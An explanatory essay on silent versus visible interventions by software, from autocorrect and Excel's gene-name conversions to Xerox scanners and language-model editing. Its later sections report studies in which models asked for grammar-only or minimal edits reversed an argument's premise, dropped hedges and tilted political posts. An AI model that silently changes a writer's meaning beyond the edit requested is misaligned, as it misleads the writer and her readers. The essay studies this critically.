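# When AI tools should act silently and when they should show what they did

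## What counts as a silent or a visible intervention?

Much of the software people use to write, search and communicate does more than carry out commands. Phone keyboards correct spelling, mail services divert spam, language models polish a paragraph or decline a request, and agents (AI systems that work through a task in many steps, using files, commands and websites) rename and delete things along the way. Users can see only some of these actions. Designers argued about which actions should be visible in undersea robots, cockpits and office computers long before chatbots existed, and most of the useful vocabulary comes from those arguments.

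An intervention is anything a tool does to a person's input, output, requests or files beyond carrying out the literal command. For example, someone types "Dear Mr Shur" on a phone, and the keyboard changes the surname to "Sure" without being asked. Correcting, editing, filtering, refusing, rerouting and acting all count, whether or not they help. An intervention is silent if the person it affects isn't told about it when it happens, and visible if that person can see it, either at the time or from a mark left in the result.

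By this definition, the keyboard's change is silent even though the typist can see "Sure" on the screen. She may catch it if she rereads the line, but nothing distinguishes that word from the ones she typed herself.

An intervention often affects more than one person, so it makes little sense to ask whether it was visible without also asking to whom. Mr Shur, the recipient, sees his name misspelt and no sign that a machine did it, so he will probably put it down to carelessness. If the keyboard had underlined its correction, the change would have been visible to the user typing the message but still silent to Mr Shur, because the underline is not sent with the message. Filters also affect the author of the filtered material. When a mail service moves a message to a spam folder, its user can at least look there, but the author, who may have no account with the service, keeps waiting for a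 reply.

### Degrees of visibility

Between a tool that asks first and a tool that hides everything lie several intermediate arrangements. The keyboard can illustrate all of them.

| Degree | What the typist gets |
|---|---|
| Asked in advance | The keyboard offers "Sure" above the keys and changes nothing until she taps it |
| Announced at the time | The word changes and a bubble briefly shows what she had typed |
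| Marked in the result | An underline stays beneath the changed word |
| Recorded in a log | A list of past changes sits in a menu, for her to open if she thinks of it |
| General notice only | A settings page states that the keyboard corrects spelling |
| Disclosed nowhere | Nothing |

The order follows how much effort and luck the typist needs to learn of a change while she can still act on it. It is only rough, because a mark that stays on the screen can work better than a bubble that vanishes while she is looking at the keys. The line between visible and silent falls just above the log, because a logged change is silent when it happens, even though she can recover it later. Being able to recover a change later matters little for one surname, but it matters a good deal when an agent has edited forty files.

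An early scale of this sort appears in Sheridan and Verplank (1978), *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, which studied underwater robots that people steer from a distance and set out the possible ways of dividing the work between operator and computer. Later authors condensed its three-page table to ten lines, and the version most engineers know comes from Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. It runs from level 1, where the human does everything, to level 10, where the computer acts alone. In the lower half the computer offers options, narrows them down, suggests one, and at level 5 carries it out if the human approves. At level 6 the human has a limited time to veto before the computer acts.

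From level 7 upwards, the computer acts without waiting for approval. The action itself could be the same at all four levels, which differ mainly in whether and when the computer informs the user. *Automation*, a chapter in the US Federal Aviation Administration's 2003 design standard, gives the same scale in plain words. At level 7 the system "executes an action and then informs the user". At level 8 it informs the user "only upon user request", and at level 9 "only if the system decides it is necessary". At level 10 it acts without human intervention, with no mention of informing anyone.

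If a tool reports every action, no message means that it did nothing. At level 9, the tool reports only what its own rules class as important, so no message could also mean that it did something that fell below the threshold. The user cannot tell which, and cannot see a mistake in the threshold any more than a mistake in the action.

The ten levels do not include a mark in the result or a general notice, both of which appear in the table above, perhaps because an operator watching one robot needs neither. Documents that pass between people need them. A single scale also suggests that more automation always means less human control, which is false of a keyboard that corrects every word and makes every correction easy to reverse. Parasuraman and his co-authors made the scheme more flexible by applying the levels separately to four stages of a task: gathering information, analysing it, choosing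 an action and carrying it out. A mail program can then be silent at one stage and visible at another, for example by hiding messages without notice but asking before it sends anything.

The FAA chapter calls automation "silent" when it gives poor feedback about its actions and their purpose, which is close to the meaning used here. It warns that silent automation can surprise its users and lead to coordination failures. For tasks with greater uncertainty and risk, it advises that automation go no further than level 4, which is suggesting a preferred option.

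### General notice and case notice

A general notice is a statement that a kind of intervention happens, such as a line on a settings page about the keyboard's spelling correction. Reading that line doesn't reveal that the keyboard changed "Shur" to "Sure" this morning. That takes a case notice, which is a message or mark showing that the intervention happened this time. The distinction comes from a philosophical debate about nudges, which are ways of arranging a choice so that people tend to choose the option the arranger thinks is better.

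*The Ethics of Nudge* (Bovens, 2008) distinguishes *type interference transparency*, where people know what sort of influence is in use, from *token interference transparency*, where they can recognise a particular instance when it occurs. The distinction addresses a puzzle in *Nudge*, the book by Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein that made the term popular. Thaler and Sunstein approve of a school cafeteria that puts healthy food first in the line because students tend to take what comes first. They object to a government that slips subliminal pictures into television programmes, even if it announces this. Such an announcement provides type interference transparency, but a cafeteria can make one too, so it cannot be what separates the two cases. Subliminal pictures lack token interference transparency.

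A strict version of this second kind might require a billboard beside the food line explaining why the carrots come before the cake. Bovens objects that such techniques "work best in the dark", so he settles for a weaker requirement. It may be enough that a watchful person could spot each instance and raise the alarm, whether or not anyone points it out. The cafeteria passes this test, but the subliminal picture fails it, at least for anyone without special equipment. Bovens insists on the test for a political reason, which is that even if a majority voted for a government that nudges, the minority who dislike being steered should still be able to tell when it is happening.

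The watchful-person test works well on software, and its result depends on the person. The typist passes easily because she knows what she meant to type and can see the altered word. Mr Shur fails it because he cannot tell a machine's error from a human one. The author of a message in a spam folder has nothing to look at, and neither does the service's own user if it deletes such messages outright. A general notice is much more useful to people who can also check individual cases. People who cannot check them have signed a blank cheque, as Bovens says of those shown subliminal images.

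One part of the argument applies poorly to AI tools, though. A nudge may stop working once somebody explains it, although *Transparency and nudging*, a later review of the experiments, found methodological problems that limit what anyone can conclude. A spelling correction works just as well with an underline beneath it. For most of what AI tools do, a case notice takes some of the user's attention but doesn't make the intervention less effective, so the reason for not disclosing the cafeteria nudge doesn't apply.

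Noticing an intervention is also different from being able to refuse it. De Marco and Douglas, in *Nudge Transparency Is Not Required for Nudge Resistibility*, question the assumption that a nudge must be transparent to be easy to resist. A typist who turns autocorrect off permanently, for example, resists every future correction without having to notice any of them. If the keyboard instead shows a notice of each correction but has no undo button, the typist knows what changed but can't undo it.

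### Seamless and seamful design

Software designers reached the same questions from the opposite starting point, the hope that computers would go unnoticed. *The Computer for the 21st Century* (Weiser, 1991) opens with "The most profound technologies are those that disappear." Mark Weiser, who worked at the Xerox PARC research laboratory, used the car as his example. A typical shop manual of the time listed twenty-two electric motors and twenty-five solenoids, which start the engine, wipe the windscreen and lock the doors. A driver who paid close attention might notice each time she activated one, "but there would be no point to it."

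Weiser is surely right about the motors, and his example supports silence about how a tool does what the user asked. A motor that locks the door when the driver presses the lock button is carrying out a command, so it does not intervene in the sense used here. The example offers little guidance on tools that depart from a command, such as a keyboard that replaces a surname with its guess at what the typist meant.

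In talks in 1994 and 1995, Weiser called seamlessness a misleading idea and asked for systems with "beautiful seams". A seam is a point where a system's workings or limits show through to the user. Chalmers and MacColl built on this in *Seamful and Seamless Design in Ubiquitous Computing*, proposing that designers treat seams as a resource for users. Their everyday example is the mobile phone. It displays signal strength because people can act on it by moving to the window. It normally hides the handover from one transmitter's cell to the next because few people can use that information, though some phones let curious users display it.

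Chalmers and MacColl also reported a failure of their own. In a Glasgow exhibition, a visitor with a handheld computer toured the rooms with two remote visitors, one in virtual reality and one on the web. Ultrasonic sensors located the handheld to within about half a metre half of the time, and to within 1.83 metres 95 per cent of the time. The shared maps nevertheless showed the visitor at an exact position, which sometimes jumped by up to two metres and left the others unsure what their companion was looking at. Chalmers and MacColl concluded that they had been "excessively seamless" and that a blurred area might have served people better. Among the policies they list for handling uncertainty, the "optimistic" one shows everything as if it were correct, and the "cautious" one shows the uncertainty. Autocorrect that swaps a word without marking the change is optimistic in this sense.

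This does not make seams good in themselves, and Chalmers and MacColl were careful not to claim that it does. *PatchLens* (2026), a paper on explaining language models to non-experts, summarises the discussion so far. No system reveals everything, so seamless and seamful design are not really rivals, and hiding something is as much a design choice as showing it.

*Seamful XAI* (Ehsan, Liao and colleagues, 2022) offers a procedure for choosing what an AI system should show. (XAI stands for explainable AI, the field that tries to make the reasons for an AI system's output understandable.) The paper defines a seam more narrowly, as a mismatch between what the designers assumed and what is true where people use the system. In its running example, lending software rejects Ahmed, one of a bank's best customers. Nadia, the loan officer, checks the software's explanation and finds nothing wrong with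 it. Ahmed has four active loans, and she cannot see that the software still applies a limit of three, although new regulations allow five. If she knew that the software was out of date, she could send the case for manual review.

The procedure starts with a team imagining how the system could break down. The team then asks what the developers could do to cause that breakdown, and writes each answer as a seam, meaning a gap between expectation and reality. Finally, it picks out the seams worth showing, which are those that help the user act on the output, contest it, or adapt it to their own purpose, and it may hide the rest.

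Ehsan and colleagues tried this with 43 people in sessions that averaged 65 minutes. The participants produced 85 seams and chose to reveal 47, of which 35 concerned the stages after deployment: incoming data, how people use the output, and updates. They kept back the other 38, even though the exercise was built around revealing things. The exact share doesn't mean much, because the researchers had told participants to treat space on the display card as scarce.

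The researchers also describe their results as formative, not evaluative. Participants liked the method and could apply it to their own projects, but nobody measured whether loan officers who see such seams make better decisions. Only five of the 43 participants were loan officers, and most of the others were researchers, designers, product managers and data scientists. *Explainable AI Reloaded* (2024), which restates the approach for the era of large language models, describes all 43 as "real-world AI users", making the evidence sound closer to practice than it was. The "user" throughout is Nadia, and there is no card for Ahmed, who bears the consequences.

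### Ease of use and oversight

People want tools they don't have to think about, but they can't oversee a tool without sometimes thinking about it. *Sensible AI* (2022) warns that effortless design can engage automatic reasoning, so that people use an output without adequate deliberation. For a doctor looking at a predicted diagnosis, it suggests a prompt to view similar cases that ended in different diagnoses. That interruption is sensible for one hard case, but a doctor who met it forty times a day would soon be clicking past it, and *Sensible AI* also warns about overloading people.

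The FAA chapter contains both demands within a few pages. Automation should keep the user informed of its mode, intent, function and output, and should report its own failures. It also "shall" not draw significant attention away from the primary task, and it should not interrupt at bad moments, such as take-off and landing. Some of the chapter's smaller rules can ease this conflict by letting the user look at information when she is ready instead of interrupting her. Incoming messages should wait in a queue, and data changed by an automatic update should stay highlighted for a while.

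Where the conflict remains, commercial pressure probably favours silence. An unwanted pop-up annoys the user at once, and she can complain about it or switch it off. A silent change tends to do its harm later and may harm somebody else, like Mr Shur or the author of a lost message. That person does not know a tool was involved and so has no reason to complain to its maker.

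## How does autocorrect decide, and should it show its changes?

The keyboard that changed "Shur" to "Sure" used a calculation that is right most of the time. Since the early 1990s, much spelling software has treated the typist as a noisy channel, an engineering term for a line that garbles some of what passes through it. The typist may mistype the word she means, so the program uses the letters she typed to work out which word she most likely meant.

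### The noisy-channel calculation

Autocorrect first needs a list of words the person might have meant. *LipSpell* (2026), a paper on spelling correction, cites Damerau's 1964 finding that more than 80 per cent of typing errors consist of one letter added, dropped or replaced, or two neighbouring letters swapped. A program can therefore find most intended words by trying every dictionary word that is one or two such errors away from what the person typed.

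Each candidate then gets a prior, meaning how common the word is in ordinary text, and a probability that somebody who meant that word would have typed exactly these letters. Church and Gale multiplied the two in 1991, so the score of a candidate w for a typed string x is P(w) × P(x | w), where the bar means "given". The string as typed is also a candidate, since people sometimes mean rare words. The program then calculates the best candidate's share of the total score and makes the replacement if that share is above some threshold.

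The invented figures below show how this works for a typo and for a surname. For simplicity, each string has only two candidates.

| Typed | Possible meaning | Prior | Chance of typing this if meant | Score | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wprd | word | 0.0004 | 0.01 | 0.000004 | 98% |
| wprd | wprd | 0.0000001 | 0.95 | 0.000000095 | 2% |
| Thier | Their | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.000002 | 95% |
| Thier | Thier | 0.0000001 | 0.95 | 0.000000095 | 5% |

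With a threshold of 90 per cent, the keyboard replaces both strings. Almost everybody would want the first replacement. The second is also probably right. In ten million typed words, people use "their" 20,000 times and misspell it as "Thier" in 20 of them. They type the surname "Thier" once. So 20 of the 21 appearances of "Thier" are mistakes.

If 20 of every 21 people who type "thier" mean "their" and the other is named Thier, the keyboard will get her name wrong every time, not 95 per cent of the time, because the inputs are the same whenever she types it. Raising the threshold to 97 per cent would protect her and still fix "wprd", but it would leave the other 20 people's misspelling uncorrected.

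The method also makes mistakes with ordinary words. *Context-sensitive Spelling Correction Using Google Web 1T 5-Gram Information* (2012) cites a 1990 example in which a program of this kind corrected "acress" to "acres" when the writer had meant "actress". The 0.95 in the table is also a simplification. *Detection is the central problem in real-word spelling correction* (2014) uses a single number like this for the chance that a typist gets a word right, and applies it to every word. For typing on a phone, 0.95 is probably too high. *Mobile Keyboard Input Decoding with Finite-State Transducers* (2017), which describes a Google keyboard, puts the error rate on touchscreens at 8 to 9 per cent per letter. If those errors were independent, more than a third of five-letter words would come out wrong, so most people wouldn't want to turn autocorrect off.

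Google's design uses the position of each tap. A touch near the border between R and T counts partly towards both letters, so "you're far" could become "you're fat". To limit such replacements, the software also scores the typed letters by themselves, using a model of which letter sequences are plausible. This ought to protect "Thier", which looks like a word, from replacement more than "wprd", which doesn't. The designers made the keyboard more cautious about replacing words because users especially dislike it when it "auto-corrupts" a correctly typed word.

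### Neural language models

Current keyboards mostly replace the fixed prior with a neural language model, which estimates how likely a word is given the words around it. *Neural Networks for Text Correction and Completion in Keyboard Decoding* (2017) reported that such models use context well but struggle when the text they receive is full of typing errors. Apple's press release *iOS 17 makes iPhone more personal and intuitive* (2023) announced a transformer, the type of network behind chatbots, that runs on the phone. An estimate quoted in *Apple's New Transformer-Powered Predictive Text Model* gives it about 34 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that a network learns. That is tiny by chatbot standards and fewer than the smallest version of GPT-2 had.

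Context helps autocorrect with some names. "Their" almost never follows "Dear Mr", so autocorrect should keep the surname "Thier" there. But in "Thier wedding is on Saturday", context favors the wrong word, because "Their wedding is on Saturday" also makes sense.

The same press release announced sentence-level corrections, to fix more kinds of grammatical mistake. These need several words of context, so they can change a word some way behind the cursor, where the typist is no longer looking. Better models probably make fewer mistakes overall, but the remaining ones may be harder to spot. Sentence-level correction also makes the keyboard more like the language models that rewrite whole passages, which can change meaning as well as spelling.

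### What autocorrect costs and saves

In *The Effects of Predictive Features of Mobile Keyboards on Text Entry Speed*, Alharbi, Stuerzlinger and Putze (2020) measured what people do when autocorrect fails. They recruited 170 people online and kept data from 150. Each participant copied 30 short phrases from a collection of real mobile emails, using their own Android phone with its autocorrect turned off. The researchers' web page provided its own autocorrect instead, so they could log every correction and compare it with the phrase the participant was copying.

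The substitute made 1,238 corrections, affecting about 3 per cent of words, and 7 per cent of them were wrong. Fixing a wrong correction took 5.5 seconds on average. Participants undid 30 per cent of the wrong corrections immediately but left 36 per cent in place, either because they didn't notice or didn't care. So roughly one correction in forty put a wrong word into the finished text. Many of the failures involved names, including Diane, Lara, Doyle and Omaha, as expected from the "Thier" calculation.

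The 36 per cent figure is hard to generalise to everyday messages. The correct phrase was on the screen throughout, which makes errors easier to catch than in one's own writing. But the participants were paid a dollar to copy other people's emails and had little reason to care whether a name like Diane was spelt correctly.

The study is sometimes more discouraging about autocorrect than its data justify. Alharbi and colleagues report that autocorrection had no significant effect on typing speed. They give a t value of 5.15 and a p value of .61, which cannot both be right, since that t value over some 4,500 phrases would be overwhelmingly significant. A misplaced decimal point would explain the mismatch, because a t of 0.515 does give a p of .61. More importantly, they compared phrases that autocorrect had changed with phrases it hadn't. Autocorrect changes text when people make mistakes,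 and phrases that people corrected by hand took about two and a half seconds longer than the rest. If autocorrected phrases were no slower than the others, autocorrect may well have been saving time.

A smaller experiment also supports this. In *Auto-Cucumber*, Alharbi and Stuerzlinger (2022) gave each of 20 people one of four keyboards: one with perfect corrections, two whose corrections failed 10 or 20 per cent of the time, and one with no autocorrect. People typed fastest with perfect corrections. They spent less time rereading their phrases with the perfect and 10 per cent versions than with the 20 per cent version or no autocorrect. Autocorrect also affected how frustrated they felt and how demanding they found the task. With only 20 people across four groups, the exact sizes of these effects are unreliable. In pilot tests, failure rates above 25 per cent left people extremely confused.

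Asking first also takes time. In the 2020 study, words that people picked from the row of suggestions above the keys took about two seconds longer than the average word. Part of that gap is probably because people used the row mostly for longer words, but they also paused for about a second before each choice. Kristensson, an engineering professor at Cambridge, describes an earlier study that also found no overall gain in speed from predictive text, though it had only 17 participants. A keyboard that asked about every correction would presumably cause a similar pause at each typo.

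### Keyboards that mark their corrections

Marking a correction in the text avoids that pause, because the correction goes ahead and the typist can look at it when she likes. *WiseType* (Alharbi, Arif and colleagues, 2019) describes a tablet keyboard that works this way. The keyboard highlights spelling mistakes in red and grammatical ones in orange. A grey underline shows where autocorrect has changed a word, and a blue one shows where the user accepted a suggestion. Tapping a marked word opens a menu of up to six alternatives, including the original.

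The design took several attempts. In the first pilot, with seven people, coloured highlights marked both mistakes and corrections. Participants mistook corrected words for errors and slowed down to deal with them, and some forgot what the colours meant. The researchers then kept the strong colours for mistakes and marked corrections with a subtler underline.

In the main experiment, 12 people, ten of whom spoke English as a second language, typed 23 phrases on WiseType and 23 on a conventional keyboard that had the same autocorrect but gave no signal when it changed a word. Average speed was 19.87 words a minute on WiseType and 16.76 on the conventional keyboard. The error rate in the finished text was 1.42 per cent on WiseType and 4.52 per cent on the conventional keyboard.

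These are large differences, but it's unclear how much of them came from showing corrections. The researchers planted grammatical errors in half the phrases and told participants to fix whatever they spotted. Only WiseType had a grammar checker, so it marked many of the planted errors and the other keyboard did not. WiseType also had the menu and a backspace gesture that deletes back to the last mistake. Alharbi and colleagues say that individual features might not have produced a significant improvement. The experiment shows that a keyboard can show all these marks without slowing people down, provided fixing a marked word is quick.

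Apple brought a simpler version to the iPhone in 2023. Apple's *How to use Auto-Correction and predictive text on your iPhone* says that autocorrect is on by default and that the keyboard in iOS 17 and later temporarily underlines each word it corrects. Tapping the word opens a menu of alternatives. MacStories' enthusiastic review, *Keyboard and Autocorrect*, adds that the underline is light blue and that the menu includes the original typing. Restoring it stops the phone from making that correction again, though the phone still flags the word in red as a possible typo.

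This matters more to Ms Thier than the underline does. Restoring her name has the same effect as raising its prior on her phone, so she has to correct it once instead of every day. If she types it once in every 10,000 words, a keyboard that used her own frequency would give the name a probability of about 98 per cent, compared with 5 per cent using the general frequency.

This doesn't change how autocorrect works on her friends' phones. Someone who writes to her twice a year may miss a brief underline and has less reason than she does to look for one.

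Apple's later changes have focused on accuracy and suggestions. The company said that iOS 26.4 improved accuracy during fast typing. TechRepublic's *Apple Testing AI-Powered 'Alternative Words' Feature for iPhone Keyboard* connects this change to long-standing complaints about missed letters and wrong corrections. In September 2026, iOS 27 added automatic proofreading for the iPhone 15 Pro and newer models, according to the release notes in 9to5Mac's *iOS 27*. Apple (2026) describes it as better suggestions for spelling and grammar as people type. If these are suggestions in the usual sense, the text doesn't change until the user accepts one, which seems safer for changes that affect whole sentences.

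### Gene names that became dates

Microsoft Excel has a much simpler kind of autocorrect, which has done more lasting damage. It converts entries that look like dates into dates. Most people who type "SEPT2" into a spreadsheet presumably mean 2 September, but SEPT2 was also the official symbol for the gene Septin 2, and MARCH1 was another gene. Excel displayed them as "2-Sep" and "1-Mar". As with "Thier", a correction that presumably suits most people was wrong for a particular group, in this case geneticists rather than a family.

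Zeeberg and colleagues warned biologists about these conversions in *Mistaken Identifiers* (2004). In *Gene name errors are widespread in the scientific literature* (2016), Ziemann, Eren and El-Osta counted the published papers affected. Their program scanned 35,175 Excel files that accompanied articles in 18 journals between 2005 and 2015. It searched columns containing gene symbols for dates and for numbers in scientific notation, which Excel also substitutes for some identifiers. The researchers then opened the suspect files to check. Of 3,597 papers with gene lists, 704, or about one in five, had at least one converted name.

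The finding drew wide press coverage, so the next few years tested whether a public warning was enough. In *Gene name errors* (2021), Abeysooriya, Soria and colleagues, including Ziemann, scanned papers from 2014 to 2020 and found errors in 3,436 of the 11,117 that had Excel gene lists, or 30.9 per cent. That rate was about half again as high as the first study's, at least partly because the improved software also caught names that had turned into five-digit numbers. But errors showed no sign of declining after 2016. People who had read the coverage knew that Excel changed gene names, but they still had no way of knowing that it had changed one in row 8,000 of their own file.

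The conversion is hard to reverse because Excel doesn't keep the letters the user typed. It stores a date as a count of days since the start of 1900, which is where the five-digit numbers come from. If a user typed SEPT2 in 2016, the cell contains 42615, and changing its format back to text gives her that number instead of the gene name.

The HUGO Gene Nomenclature Committee, which approves the names of human genes, dealt with the problem by renaming only 27 of the roughly 20,000 genes that code for proteins. But gene lists are long, and a random selection of 1,000 genes would include at least one of the 27 about three times in four, so a low error rate per name leads to a high error rate per paper. The harm in each case may be small, since a paper's main findings seldom depend on one row of a supplementary file. But other researchers who reuse the list will lose the same genes each time,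 and may never learn that they were on it.

The committee announced the policy in its 2020 guidelines. SEPT1 became SEPTIN1 and MARCH1 became MARCHF1. The decision was practical, but it was also rather remarkable for a science to change its vocabulary to suit the default settings of an office program. The new names could not correct files that already existed.

In October 2023, nineteen years after the first warning, Microsoft added a setting that lets users stop Excel from turning letters and numbers into dates. Users can now also ask for a message when Excel is about to convert data in a file it is opening. That message is a case notice, which the warnings of 2004 and 2016 could not provide. But the conversion remains on by default, so the setting mainly helps people who already know about the problem.

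### The scanner that changed digits

In *Xerox scanners/photocopiers randomly alter numbers in scanned documents* (2013), the German computer scientist David Kriesel described errors that, unlike a date in a column of genes, didn't look odd. A company had scanned a building plan on a Xerox office machine. The original gave the areas of three rooms as 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42 square metres, but the scan gave all three as 14.13. People noticed because the rooms were plainly different sizes.

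The cause was a method of making files smaller. The machine divided a page into small patches, each about the size of a character, and looked for patches that resembled one another. When two were similar enough, it stored only one and used it in both places. This works well when both patches show the same letter, but when one shows a 6 and the other an 8, the scan contains a sharp but wrong digit. Ordinary compression makes a poor image blurry, so readers know to check the original, but Xerox's method gave them no such warning.

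Xerox first replied that this could happen only at the lowest quality setting, where the machine's menus included a notice that characters might be substituted. Kriesel then reproduced the fault at higher settings, and Xerox acknowledged a software error and issued a patch. Even where the notice was accurate, it was of little use. The person who chose the setting might have read it, but the person who later opened the scan would not have, and neither could tell which digits might be wrong. Many offices scan papers so that they can throw them away, after which nobody can recover the original number.

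### What made silence harmful

The error rate alone is a poor guide to the harm in these cases. Autocorrect in the 2020 keyboard study was wrong 7 per cent of the time, far more often than Excel was wrong about genes, but its errors usually wasted a few seconds. The harm depended mostly on what the affected people could do about an error.

| Case | Can the person notice? | Can she undo it? | Who bears the errors? |
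|---|---|---|---|
| "wprd" becomes "word" | Yes, on rereading | Yes, in seconds | Anybody, now and then |
| "Thier" becomes "Their" | The sender may; the recipient sees only a mistake | Only before sending | The same people each time |
| SEPT2 becomes 2-Sep | Rarely, in a long list | Only from another copy | Anybody who studies those genes |
| 21.11 becomes 14.13 | Only if the number is implausible | Only from the paper original | Anybody who relies on the scan |

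The frequency of autocorrect's mistakes helps in one way, because people learn to expect them and may reread a message before sending it. When a scanner is right for years, its users learn not to check its output. A notice about the specific case is therefore most useful when errors are rare, which is also when users are least likely to ask for one.

Developers can also easily miss errors that repeatedly affect the same people. Averaged over all users, the "Thier" correction succeeds 20 times in 21, and a test on ordinary office spreadsheets would include hardly any gene symbols. To find these failures, developers would have to measure how often each user reverses the same correction, or test separately with names and technical terms.

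So autocorrect should show its changes, though it doesn't need to ask the user to confirm each one. At the rate in the 2020 study, an underline would appear about once every 33 words. Thirteen out of fourteen underlines would mark a correct change, so people may well stop looking at them. A keyboard could use a stronger mark for the changes most likely to introduce a serious error, such as replacing a capitalised word that could be a name, and keep that mark visible until the message is sent. In a spreadsheet with 10,000 rows, which few people will reread, the software should leave the text as typed and offer the date as a suggestion.

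## What happens when a tool changes the meaning and not just the spelling?

Autocorrect replaces a word or two and leaves the rest of the text alone. A language model asked to fix a paragraph's grammar usually generates a whole new paragraph, one word or part of a word at a time. Most of the new words match the old ones, but any word can change, including those that were fine.

Suppose the typist asks a model to tidy a line to Mr Shur: "I could maybe come on the 14th if the boiler's working by then." The model returns "I look forward to coming on the 14th, once the boiler is working." The new sentence is smoother, but it makes both the visit and the repair sound settled when she had presented them as uncertain. A wrong autocorrection often leaves a noticeably odd word. Nothing looks odd here, so to catch the change she would have to compare the new sentence with what she meant, and she probably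 asked for help so that she could stop thinking about it.

### Grammar edits that changed the argument

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) compares edits by models with edits by people. It uses 86 essays about self-driving cars that university students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and revised after feedback from an expert. The researchers gave the same drafts and feedback to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, with instructions ranging from general improvement to minimal or grammar-only edits.

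One student wrote that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that "perhaps America is not ready" for self-driving cars. When told to correct the grammar, Claude Haiku changed the first part to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" and kept the conclusion but dropped "perhaps". This reversed the premise, so the argument no longer makes sense. Even when told to make minimal edits, the models used 40 to 87 per cent more adjectives and 31 to 56 per cent fewer pronouns.

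The paper's main measure of meaning is less convincing than its examples. The researchers turned each essay into an embedding, a list of numbers that puts similar texts close together, and measured how far each revision moved. The models' revisions moved further than the students' own, and mostly in the same direction. But embeddings reflect style as well as content, so a more formal version of the same argument would move too. Some of the expert feedback also asked for changes of content, which makes the grammar-only test harder to interpret. The feedback can't fully explain the changes, though, because emotional language shifted even more when the researchers left it out.

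Abdulhai and her co-authors also ran a trial in which 100 people wrote about whether money leads to happiness, 55 of them with access to a model. The share of neutral essays was 69 per cent higher among heavy users of the model than among people who had no access. Participants chose how much to use it, so people with weaker opinions may have let it do more of the writing. The heavy users said their essays were less in their own voice, yet they were about as satisfied as everyone else, so developers who wait for complaints may not hear about this kind of change.

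### Small shifts in political posts

A writer can catch a reversed clause by rereading. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) looked for changes too small to notice in any one text. They tested nine models from the Llama, GPT, Gemma, Ministral and Qwen families. The models either turned a written argument into a social media post or improved an existing post, a service LinkedIn offered for more than two years before withdrawing it. The texts covered 13 contested topics, including abortion, gun control, nuclear energy, feminism and atheism. The instructions told the models to preserve the writer's voice and meaning. Each model rewrote each text 15 times, five for each of three wordings of the request.

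Five classifiers then scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour), and the researchers subtracted the original's score from the rewrite's. For each topic in the post-improvement test, they sampled up to 200 posts from each side. They counted only rewrites that stayed on the writer's side, since few people would publish a post that argued against their own view.

Gemma 3 12B, the model they describe in most detail, shifted posts towards support for every topic in that test except atheism, where it shifted them towards opposition. All of these shifts were statistically significant, and the other models behaved similarly with a few exceptions. The scores reflect how confidently the classifiers can place a text, so a post that puts the same view more plainly would also get a more extreme score. But that would push supporters' scores up and opponents' scores down, which should largely cancel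 out in a balanced sample, so it doesn't explain a shift in one direction.

Asking a model for its opinion is a poor way to predict its editing bias. The correlation between stated opinion and editing bias was 0.41, so opinion accounts for only about 17 per cent of the variation in bias. The models expressed a positive view of atheism, for example, but tended to edit posts against it.

Tsirtsis and colleagues then modelled what happens when people respond to one another's edited posts. Each person's opinion is a weighted average of the view she started with and the views her contacts appear to hold. Let λ be the weight on her own starting view, and let m be the share of an opinion that survives the edit, with the rest pulled towards a fixed point set by the AI. In the simplest version, where everybody has the same λ, influence is balanced and the AI edits every post, the eventual shift in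 average opinion equals the initial bias multiplied by

(1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m)).

If λ is 0.3 and m is 0.9, this is 0.7 / 0.37, or about 1.9, so a tilt of two points on a hundred-point scale would grow to nearly four. In simulations on real social networks, the shift reached 8.9 times the initial bias at the most extreme setting. The simulated users of the tool ran every post through the same model, so that figure is a poor forecast for any actual platform, and the direction of the effect seems more certain than its size.

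A notice on each post would hardly help here. A writer could check every word, decide that each edit was a fair version of her view, and still contribute to a tilt that appears only across thousands of posts. Finding that tilt takes an audit. The researchers audited a feature of X that uses the model Grok to explain other people's posts. Grok's explanations supported the stance of anti-abortion posts more often than that of pro-choice posts. X publishes the feature's instructions, so the researchers could remove them one at a time. When they removed a line that asked for insights "challenging mainstream narratives", the bias was no longer statistically significant. Outsiders could find the cause because the instructions were public, though readers could not learn anything about a particular explanation from them.

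### Losses over many edits

Small changes also add up when a document passes through a model repeatedly, even though someone checking any single pass might find it acceptable. If each pass keeps 98 per cent of the facts, about 96 per cent (0.98 × 0.98) remain after two passes, 82 per cent after ten and 67 per cent after twenty.

Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) measured such losses in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*. A complicated edit has no single correct result to compare with, so they chose edits that can be reversed. In one, a model splits an accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merges them back in date order in a fresh session. Two perfect edits would restore the original, so any real difference is an error. The researchers chained ten of these round trips, making 20 edits, and tested 19 models on documents from 52 fields, including crystallography,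 music notation and recipes.

The table gives the similarity to the original, out of 100, for the three best models and one older one. The last column gives the share of runs in which at least one round trip lowered the similarity by ten points or more.

| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 | After 20 | Runs with a large drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 38% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 50% |
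| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 55% |
| GPT 4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 | 96% |

The three best models lost 25 per cent on average, and the average across all 19 was about half. The paper describes this as a share of document content, which is slightly loose because the score is a weighted measure designed for each field. For a recipe, for example, ingredients and steps count for 40 per cent each and tips for 20.

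Large drops in a few round trips caused about 80 per cent of the damage, while other round trips were nearly perfect, so the loss was much less even than the steady 2 per cent in the sum above suggests. A user who checked the first few edits could easily find nothing wrong and stop checking, as people did with the Xerox scanners. Weaker models mostly deleted material, but the best ones mostly left it in and introduced errors, so the document would still look complete.

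The test is harsh in some ways, because nobody reviewed the document between edits and, in the main experiment, the model had to write out the whole file each time. Four GPT models scored about six points lower when given tools for editing files and running code, though the researchers used only a basic set-up. In Microsoft's follow-up post, *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, the research team called the benchmark a stress test and pointed out that commercial systems can add checks. Python code lost less than 1 per cent on average.

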